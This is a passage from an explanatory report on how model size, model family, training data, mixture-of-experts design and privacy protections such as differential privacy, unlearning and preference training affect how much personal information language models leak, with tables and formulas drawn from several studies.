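Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that it does, because the largest model had the largest absolute gain. Qwen3-8B gained 9 people, Qwen3.5-397B gained 17, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, gained 43. The difference between 9 and 17 could be chance, but DeepSeek-V3.1's gain is clearly larger than the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 also made the largest share of the gain still possible for it, 25%, compared with 9% for Qwen3.5-397B and 4.5% for Qwen3-8B.

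The absolute gain is the better measure here. The models rank in the opposite order by relative gain, but the smallest model's tenfold increase starts from a single correct address.

Gains in the free lists did not follow the order of model size. Qwen3.5-397B gained 60 addresses, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 33 and Qwen3-8B gained 16. DeepSeek-V3.1 already listed many addresses before the training, so the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have restricted its gain. A model could also refuse by returning an empty list, and the researchers did not count these refusals, so some of Qwen3.5-397B's gain may come from refusing less often.

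Even a consistent trend with model size would not show that size was responsible, because the models also differ in family, pretraining data and how often they refuse. The researchers also chose a separate learning rate for each model, and the rate was eight times as high for the two larger ones.

Earlier training to follow instructions could also distort the comparison, because it can hide memorized text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book's wording Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce at different stages of training. The base model reproduced up to 92%, while the version trained to follow instructions reproduced 10.5% to 24.5%. Fine-tuning that version on another author's novels raised the figure to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

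All three models in the Enron experiment had already been through instruction training, so a large gain could mean that a model had stored more addresses or that its instruction training had hidden more of them. Testing the base models as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

The new training data also seems to matter. In related tests on other large models, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on old, widely available novels led the models to reproduce long passages from an unrelated book, while fine-tuning on computer-generated stories led them to reproduce very little. They suggest that re-exposure depends on fine-tuning with text the model already saw in pretraining. Questions based on Wikipedia would fit this explanation, but the evidence for it comes from experiments with books and may not hold for contact details.

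## Why do model families of the same size leak different amounts?

One model can reproduce at least twice as many identifiers as another with about the same number of parameters, and a small model from one family can leak more than a much larger one from another. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data, including its size, how often each detail occurred in it and what the developer filtered out. The shape of the network seems to matter less. Developers disclose little about their data, so outsiders can rarely tell which cause explains a particular gap.

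### Three models fine-tuned with the same settings

Furukawa and Oprea repeated their experiment on invented patients with Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, using the same settings as for Qwen2.5-7B. With a symptom summary in the prompt and five answers allowed, fine-tuning raised the recall of email addresses by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen, 4.4 in Llama and far less in DeepSeek. The ranking also depended on the type of identifier, as Qwen leaked more home cities than Llama but fewer dates of birth.

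The same settings may not suit every family equally well. Furukawa and Oprea trained for ten passes but used the version saved after the fifth because it worked best for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out conversations. DeepSeek-LLM-7B might have needed more passes or a higher learning rate to learn the same records. The developer's other models also don't necessarily share its low score. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest recall of the three models that Zhang and Mireshghallah tested on Enron addresses.

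How Qwen compares with Llama depends on the method used to search for answers. The table shows the share of email addresses recovered after fine-tuning, with fifty answers allowed.

| What the tester knows | Search method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record without identifiers | Repeated sampling | 6.2% | 12.6% |
| | Beam search | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| | Wider search | 19.9% | 20.0% |
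| Name and symptom summary | Repeated sampling | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| | Beam search | 15.4% | 15.3% |
| | Wider search | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Name only | Repeated sampling | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| | Beam search | 10.1% | 12.3% |
| | Wider search | 15.9% | 19.8% |

Llama appears to leak about twice as much as Qwen under repeated sampling, but the two models leak about the same amount when tested with the more thorough methods, unless the tester knows only a name. Qwen had apparently learned about as many addresses as Llama, but they were harder to obtain by sampling.

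### Six models fine-tuned on court judgments

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) compared more families while developing a privacy defence. They fine-tuned six models for four passes on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, generated text from empty prompts, and searched it for names, places and terms for national or religious groups. Like Lukas and colleagues, they excluded identifiers that the model already produced before fine-tuning.

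Precision is the share of the identifiers in the output that occur in the training data. Recall is the share of the identifiers in the training data that appear in the output. The table gives averages over the three kinds of identifier for the models without any defence.

| Model | Parameters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 38.2% ± 5.0 | 5.4% ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 41.6% ± 5.6 | 7.0% ± 1.5 |
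| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 40.0% ± 7.6 | 10.9% ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 45.0% ± 8.4 | 4.3% ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 48.3% ± 6.1 | 5.2% ± 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 60.1% ± 8.6 | 2.9% ± 0.2 |

Recall rises with size within GPT-2 and within Qwen3, but size does not predict the order across families. GPT-2 Large has the highest recall, although two of the other models have more parameters. Llama 3.2 1B is more than eight times the size of GPT-2 Small but has about half its recall. Llama also has the highest precision, so a name in its output is more likely to be real than one from any other model tested.

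If recall and precision both count each distinct identifier once, dividing recall by precision gives the number of identifiers a model wrote as a fraction of the number in the training data. This is 0.27 for GPT-2 Large and 0.05 for Llama, so GPT-2 Large wrote nearly six times as many distinct identifiers. Llama's low recall may reflect what it tends to write when the prompt is empty, rather than how much it memorized. A test that supplied the opening words of each judgment could rank the models differently.

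How much a given model leaks is also uncertain. Lukas and colleagues found the same order among the three sizes of GPT-2 on court judgments, but reported recall about twice as high as in the table. The two teams counted different kinds of identifier. Hughes and colleagues used an automatic tagger that is about 86% accurate, and terms such as "Turkish" do little to identify a particular person. Their ± figures come from repeating the sampling three times, not the fine-tuning.

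### Two families that share a training dataset

Pythia and GPT-Neo make a cleaner comparison because their developers trained both on the Pile. Makhlouf and colleagues compared two pairs of similarly sized models. In one pair, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M produced nearly the same number of real Enron details for each prompt style.

In the larger pair, Pythia-1.4B produced more personal data than GPT-Neo-1.3B in five of six comparisons, but the confidence intervals overlap in all except one. In that one, email addresses under a blank header, Pythia produced 53% more. Pythia-1.4B is only about 8% larger, which would add about 7% if leakage grew at the same rate as between the two largest Pythia models in the experiment. The developers also used different training settings, so Makhlouf and colleagues do not attribute the gap to architecture. They conclude that architecture had no consistent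 effect.

When the training data was roughly the same, the difference in how much the families leaked was small or moderate. Two pairs of old models cannot establish a rule, but the results fit the view that training data causes much of the larger differences elsewhere.

### How training data differs between families

Model families can differ in architecture, which is the design of the network, such as the number and width of its layers. They can also differ in training data, number of training tokens, deduplication, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and any later tuning. Researchers often attribute differences between families to architecture, but comparing families does not separate its effect from those of the other factors. The table shows how much two of these other factors vary among models of similar size, using figures that Makhlouf and colleagues compiled for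 a separate test of how well models infer personal traits.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, approximately | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 290 | 32 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 860 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 36 |

The number of training tokens varies 18-fold, while the number of layers varies by less than a third. More tokens should dilute a given set of personal details, as they did in the Hubble experiment. If Ada Quill's address occurred 50 times in each dataset, its share of Qwen3's dataset would be one-eighteenth of its share of Llama 2's. But a larger dataset drawn from more of the web may also contain more copies of the address, which would offset some or all of the dilution. Token counts alone don't show which effect is stronger.

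Deduplication reduces the number of copies, but it may leave an identifier that recurs in many different documents. Thousands of addresses still occurred at least 50 times in the Pile's deduplicated copy of the Enron emails. Two companies can therefore both describe their data as deduplicated even if one has many more copies of the same phone number than the other. In the Hubble experiment, memorization depended on both the number of copies and when they appeared during training.

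Some developers also filter out personal information before training. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first open Gemma models, describes automated filtering of certain personal information and other sensitive data. Filters make mistakes, and developers may remove different kinds of information.

The same report shows how training data can distort a comparison. Google's researchers first compared Gemma with the earlier PaLM models on text from the PaLM training data. Gemma appeared to memorize much less, largely because its own training data overlapped little with that text. A second estimate put Gemma's memorization of its own training data at about the same rate as PaLM's. A test on Enron emails has the same weakness when a developer has not disclosed whether the emails were in the training data.

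### Depth, vocabulary and instruction tuning

The Hubble project provides the best evidence on network design. Wei and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers on the same 100 billion tokens, adjusting layer width so that each model had about 1.2 billion parameters. The 32-layer model memorized slightly more than the 16-layer one, and the 8-layer model memorized less.

A fourfold difference in depth had a modest effect. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the table above differ far less in depth, so depth is unlikely to explain a twofold gap between them. The experiment used only one small model size and apparently one training run per depth, but its result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that depth and width made little difference to storage capacity.

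The tokenizer affects what a parameter count means. A model stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and many models have separate tables for reading and writing tokens. Wei and colleagues replaced Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with one of about 50,000. In their smaller model, each row has 2,048 numbers, so the two tables contain

$$2 \times 2{,}048 \times 50{,}000 \approx 205 \text{ million parameters}$$

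With the larger vocabulary, the token embeddings would contain 524 million parameters, leaving about 680 million for the layers of a 1.2-billion-parameter model instead of nearly a billion. Two small models with the same total can therefore differ considerably in how many parameters they have for processing text.

Tokenizers can also distort the test. Fifty tokens cover more text when a tokenizer's vocabulary contains longer fragments, so a prompt of fixed token length may give one family more context than another. None of the comparisons above varies only the tokenizer, and its effect on leaked identifiers remains unknown.

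Instruction tuning is easier to isolate because developers often release a model both with and without it. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned both versions of Qwen2.5-7B on their medical data. With only a name in the prompt and 25 answers allowed, the version without instruction tuning reproduced 6.6% of email addresses before fine-tuning and 14.1% after. The instruction-tuned version went from 3.1% to 11.4%, a slightly larger gain of 8.3 points compared with 7.5. Earlier instruction tuning thus lowered leakage but did not prevent the model from learning new addresses. Someone comparing an instruction-tuned model from one family with a model from another family that lacks instruction tuning could easily mistake this difference for one between the families.

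### Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes

For some models, even the parameter count is ambiguous. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a part of each layer with many parallel parts, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If *h* is the model's internal representation of a token, the output is

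$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

where *Eᵢ* is an expert, *gᵢ* is the weight that the router gives it and *k* is the number of experts in use. The total count includes every expert, and the active count includes only the parameters that process a given token. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) explains that the total determines how much memory the model needs and the active count determines the cost of running it. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active.

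Predictions of leakage depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. This Qwen model is 29 times as large as a dense model of 8 billion parameters by total count, but less than three times as large by active count. If the number of leaked addresses grew with the square root of size, which is within the range of the true-prefix tests, the Qwen model would be expected to leak 5.4 times as many addresses as the dense model based on total parameters, or 1.7 times as many based on active parameters.

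The available evidence suggests that how much a model can memorize depends more on its total number of parameters than on the number it uses for each token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small models to memorize a synthetic phone book. Mixture-of-experts models performed as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, although they used far fewer for each token. The same was roughly true on questions about world knowledge, but the dense models did better on reasoning tasks.

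Jelassi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose a one-layer model must memorize a yes-or-no label for each of *n* random inputs. A dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to *n*. With *K* experts and a representation of width *m*, a mixture of experts can do it with approximately

$$\text{active} \approx \frac{n}{K} + Km, \qquad \text{total} \approx n + Km$$

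leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a million inputs, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the active count is about 20,000 and the total is about 1,010,000. Each expert stores about a hundredth of the labels, and the router finds the right expert. The total must still grow with the amount of information, as in a dense model.

Experiments with repeated data give similar results. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed number of tokens, repeating smaller and smaller sets of unique text to reach that number. Dense models with 80 million parameters could train on the same data about eight times before they became noticeably worse at predicting new text. The limit was about four times for mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters. At 32 repetitions, the mixture-of-experts models did worse than the dense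 models, which they had outperformed with fewer repetitions.

The degree of overfitting followed the total number of parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters fell between two mixture-of-experts models in overfitting, one with 158 million and the other with 244 million, each with only 80 million active. Jha and colleagues found that the router settles early in training, so each expert keeps learning from the same small part of the data. They suggest this makes overfitting worse.

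Those experiments measured prediction error, not leaked identifiers, and used models trained from scratch. But fine-tuning also repeats a small dataset, often for three to five passes, so a mixture-of-experts model may memorize more of a company's records than its active parameter count suggests. Staufer's test of biographical facts about real people offers a little support, since Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3 billion active parameters, scored higher than the dense Qwen3-8B.

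### What developers publish about memorization

Some developers test their own models using training data that outsiders can't access. *Gemini 2.5* lists earlier audits for models including PaLM, Gemma and Llama 3. In Google's usual test, researchers sample passages from the training data, give the model 50 tokens from each and check whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. They used more than 700,000 documents for *Gemini 2.5* and about a million samples for *VaultGemma* (2025).

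Memorization rates can differ greatly even among models with the same brand name, so a company's older models are a poor guide to its newer ones. *Gemma 2* reports rates below 0.1%, lower than for earlier models of similar size. One Gemma 2 model had a much lower rate with near-copies included than Gemma 1 had for exact copies alone. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives even lower rates. *VaultGemma* attributes the decline across generations to changes in architecture and training recipe, but does not separate their effects.

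Google's researchers look for personal information in memorized passages using a service that has broad rules and probably flags too much. That makes it more reassuring that the service found none for Gemma 3 and the Gemini 2 models, but it may have searched few passages. If 0.1% of 700,000 outputs were memorized, there would be only 700 passages to check, and finding no personal information in 700 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% of memorized passages.

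The rate of personal information in Gemma 2's memorized data, 0.00026%, is hard to interpret. Even one case at that rate would require about 385,000 memorized passages. Since less than 0.1% of outputs were memorized, the researchers would have had to test more than 385 million passages. The percentage may instead be a share of all tested outputs, in which case the rate among memorized passages would be at least a thousand times higher.

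These audits also miss identifiers that appear outside memorized passages. Hayes and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the extraction of personal information and other sensitive text separately, since an average over ordinary passages can hide it.

Published tests of closed models are even harder to relate to size. Google has not disclosed the parameter count of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its report gives a single finding on personal information for the Gemini 2 models as a group, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the larger ones memorized more. The same problem applies to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

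### What a parameter count can predict

Parameter count usually predicts which model within a pretrained family will reproduce more identifiers, but it often fails to predict this across families, even when the test is the same. In the true-prefix test by Nazare and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B completed nearly twice as many phone numbers as Qwen2.5 3B and 36% more than Qwen2.5 7B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

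A model's parameter count sets a rough upper limit on how much it can store, but personal identifiers take up too little space for this limit to be much help in predicting how many a model retains. That number depends on the training data and how the developer used it.

A 3-billion-parameter model from one company is not necessarily safer than a 7-billion-parameter model from another. Someone choosing between them could compare their safety much better by fine-tuning both on the same invented records, with settings suited to each, and then searching thoroughly for the identifiers.

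## Do privacy protections work equally well at every model size?

In the experiment on hospital letters, privacy protections did not work equally well at every model size. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, lowered the number of names that the two smaller Llama models produced but made no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Training a model to prefer masked text worked best in the largest model, where it almost eliminated correct names. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and differential privacy may appear to fail in the largest model mainly because that model could produce names without being trained on the letters.

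### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. The usual algorithm is called DP-SGD. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) and Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, describe how it differs from ordinary training:

1. The program draws each batch at random, so that every record has the same small chance of being in it.
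2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record, which is the adjustment to the parameters that this record alone calls for. If the gradient is longer than a limit *c*, the program shortens it to *c*. This step is called clipping.
3. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before it updates the model.
4. It keeps a running total of the privacy lost over all updates.

For a batch *S* in which record *x* has gradient *gₓ*, the update uses

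$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\sum_{x \in S} \frac{g_x}{\max(1, \|g_x\|/c)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 c^2 I)\right)$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. The guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one record. For any set of possible trained models *A*,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta$$

Here *M* is the training procedure, ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller budget means stronger protection. To compare model sizes, Szep and colleagues used a budget of 6 and a δ of 0.00001. Suppose training without Ada Quill's letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that outputs her phone number in reply to a certain prompt. Since e⁶ is about 403, including the letter can raise that chance to at most about 0.04%.

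### Unlearning and preference training

The other two protections act after ordinary fine-tuning, and neither comes with a guarantee.

In unlearning by self-distillation, a program takes the model's own scores for the next token, lowers the score of the token to be forgotten, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. If the first token of a name has a probability of 60% and the program subtracts 5 from its score, the target probability is about 1%. Szep and colleagues applied this method to 6,000 names from the hospital letters but tested leakage on other names. They therefore measured whether unlearning some names makes a model less likely to produce others, but not how well the method removes the names it targets.

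Preference training shows the model two continuations of the same text and rewards it for favouring one. Szep and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), with the original text as the rejected continuation and a copy with masked identifiers as the preferred one. For a context *x*, masked text *m* and original text *o*, DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{f_\theta(m \mid x)}{f_0(m \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(o \mid x)}{f_0(o \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

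where *f*₀ is the model before this stage. The loss falls as the masked version gains probability relative to the original. A small β lets the model move further from its starting point, and the researchers needed an unusually small value, 0.01, to get enough masking. They trained on 5,636 pairs.

### Results at three sizes

The table gives the number of correct names in the enhanced test with greedy decoding, and the number of different names in brackets. The task score measures how similar the generated follow-up plans are to the real ones.

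| Llama model | Base | Ordinary fine-tuning | Differential privacy | Unlearning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, names | 25 (15) | 91 (15) | 30 (11) | 31 (13) | 31 (13) |
| 1B, task score | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.708 |
| 3B, names | 40 (22) | 57 (25) | 23 (13) | 37 (20) | 26 (13) |
| 3B, task score | 0.548 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 |
| 8B, names | 83 (41) | 48 (29) | 50 (29) | 51 (22) | 3 (3) |
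| 8B, task score | 0.399 | 0.739 | 0.715 | 0.635 | 0.701 |

The benefit at 1 billion parameters is smaller than it looks, because the 91 comes from an unusual run. Over repeated runs, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 45.6 correct names, compared with 27.3 for differential privacy, 29.0 for unlearning and 31.0 for preference training. The average number of different names was 14.0 without protection and between 13.0 and 13.8 with it. In the smallest model, the protections mainly reduced how often names were repeated and barely changed how many different people were named.

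Preference training had a much larger effect in the 8-billion-parameter model. It lowered the task score from 0.739 to 0.701, but kept 89% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The result also held when the researchers drew 32 random samples per prompt in the ordinary test. Correct answers fell from 226 to 14 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 133 to 25 in the 3-billion-parameter model, with almost no drop in the smaller model's task score.

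Szep and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of the preference signal. This is plausible, but a model that has learned to write placeholders may still store the names. When the prompt described a data recovery task, the smallest model's cross-memorization count was almost as high after preference training (45,124) as before, though most of those names were probably copied from the prompt. The researchers did not repeat this test on the larger models.

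Unlearning was the least attractive option at 8 billion parameters. It reduced the number of different names from 29 to 22 but lowered task performance far more than any other option.

### Why might differential privacy stop helping at 8 billion parameters?

The formal guarantee does not depend on the parameter count, so it does not weaken as models grow. A count of 50 names is compatible with the guarantee.

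The most likely explanation is that the protection had little to remove. The 8-billion-parameter model got 83 names right before fine-tuning, and differential privacy does nothing about names that a model can guess or copy from the prompt. With enough noise, fine-tuning would teach the model nothing and the count would stay near 83. Das, Kolling and colleagues' *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to expect a small effect. It found that LoRA alone protected sensitive text almost as well as differential privacy, and Szep and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning already used a form of LoRA.

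The results from the hospital's pathology reports fit this explanation. In the smallest Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the cross-memorization count for all identifiers from 265 to 130, while fine-tuning with differential privacy left it almost unchanged at 269. Szep and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupted the model and triggered extra identifiers. A simpler reading is that the noisy training changed the model less, so it kept producing guesses like the base model's. It also scored much lower on the task, at 0.55 compared with 0.86.

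The guarantee also applies to each letter separately, but a name can appear in several. For a name in three letters, the factor of 403 becomes e¹⁸, or about 66 million, which is too large to be a practical limit. Szep and colleagues note that differential privacy hides who contributed a record but does not account for whom the record is about. Their data did not group letters by patient, so they could not apply the guarantee to all of a patient's letters together. This gap would matter more for larger models if they need fewer repetitions to learn a name.

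The results may also reflect chance, because the researchers trained the larger models only once with each method. Three runs of the smallest model with differential privacy gave 30, 31 and 21 names, so the difference between 48 and 50 is too small to be meaningful. There is some sign that differential privacy works less well in larger models. In the enhanced test, it reduced cross-memorization counts by 52% in the smallest model, 37% in the middle one and 13% in the largest, but these counts also varied widely between runs.

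### Other tests of differential privacy

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 117 and 774 million parameters on Enron emails under the same privacy budget and found that the larger model memorized more on average. They measured memorization by searching for the shortest prompt that made each model output a given string, such as a signature with a phone number. However, they chose the 13 strings because the larger model had memorized them when trained without protection, which may exaggerate the gap. One signature also appeared in 925 of the 33,508 training emails, and a guarantee designed for single emails gives little useful protection to text repeated that often.

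In tests on invented authors, the privacy budget alone was a poor guide to leakage. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and a budget of 8 revealed more than 80% of the tested details with some training settings and very few with others. Higher learning rates and more updates both increased memorization.

Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, compared four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They planted 20 invented network identifiers, such as device addresses, in synthetic security records, with ten copies of each. They then ranked each identifier by the model's loss among 100 similar alternatives and calculated

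$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 101 - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

An identifier in first place scores 6.7, and one that the model does not favour scores about 1. The table gives averages over three training runs. In the last column, the researchers used no differential privacy but replaced the identifiers with codes before training, then tested the originals. (That column averages the identifiers slightly differently.)

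| Model | No protection | Budget of 8 | Budget of 2 | Identifiers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.49 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.60 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.48 | 2.60 | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.98 | 2.68 | 2.92 | 2.16 |

The two larger models had higher exposure scores even with differential privacy, but this is weak evidence that it protected them less. They also scored higher when the identifiers had been replaced, and in that case they should never have seen the originals. Much of the remaining exposure is therefore probably a general tendency to assign those strings high probability. The models also come from different families, so the difference may not be due to size.

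Noise explains little of the improvement. Private training used larger batches, so it made about 300 updates instead of 2,400. When Kapelinski and Kreutz cut ordinary training to 300 updates, exposure fell about as much as it had with private training, and adding noise did not reduce it significantly further. The same may be true of the hospital experiment, where the batches were eight times as large with differential privacy as without.

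*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no steady trend with size. With a privacy budget of 0.5 and a standard private version of LoRA, the score for reproducing planted text was 27 for GPT-2, 11 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 380 for a 3-billion-parameter one and 5 for Mistral-7B. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) systematically models how size affects performance, but not how it affects leakage.

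Google instead applied differential privacy while pretraining VaultGemma. Its researchers detected no memorized passages in that model but found some in every Gemma version trained without differential privacy. This protection does not extend to later fine-tuning. When Kapelinski and Kreutz fine-tuned the models without privacy protection, VaultGemma memorized the planted identifiers about as much as Gemma 3 1B did.

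### Removing identifiers before training

Removing identifiers from the fine-tuning data is difficult because it is hard to find them all. Furukawa and Oprea used Microsoft's Presidio software to replace identifiers in their medical and legal conversations with labels. It caught every email address but only 62% of locations. It also masked many harmless numbers, including medication quantities, and only 13% of its date and time labels were correct.

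General writing quality fell only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out text, rose from 2.37 to 2.47 for the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 for the legal data. Quality fell much more when a user asked for something that required personal details, such as an email with a phone number. Models trained on the original data never left a placeholder in these replies. After removal, only 64.3% of medical replies and 84.8% of legal ones were free of placeholders. The hospital experiment could not have detected this effect of masking, because its correct follow-up plans also contained placeholders.

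Furukawa and Oprea did not report how much the models leaked after removal, or compare the effect of removal across model sizes. Kapelinski and Kreutz's replacement codes reduced exposure by 40% to 61% in their four models, with no clear relation to size. The models did not noticeably memorize the codes. The method covered only structured fields, where identifiers are easy to find, and not free text such as a doctor's letter.

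### What to test before choosing a size

Someone who plans to fine-tune on personal records can compare the candidate models directly, with the intended protection in place:

1. **Run the leakage test on each base model first.** Without the base model's 83 names, the 50 names from the protected 8-billion-parameter Llama model would look like memorization of the letters.
2. **Fine-tune each size several times with different random seeds.** Three runs are a reasonable minimum, and more are better if the results vary widely.
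3. **Count both total and different identifiers.** A protection can lower one and barely change the other, as in the smallest Llama model.
4. **Use greedy decoding and repeated sampling.** In the ordinary test of the smallest Llama model, differential privacy lowered the greedy count from 1 to 0, but the count over 32 samples rose from 71 to 91.

A lower probability for the correct identifier is not enough to show that a protection works. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress identifiers by altering internal features of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Of 36 attempts, 17 succeeded when judged by probability alone. Only one still passed when they also required the identifier to drop in the model's ranking of possible answers and the effect to be at least five times that of a random change of the same size.
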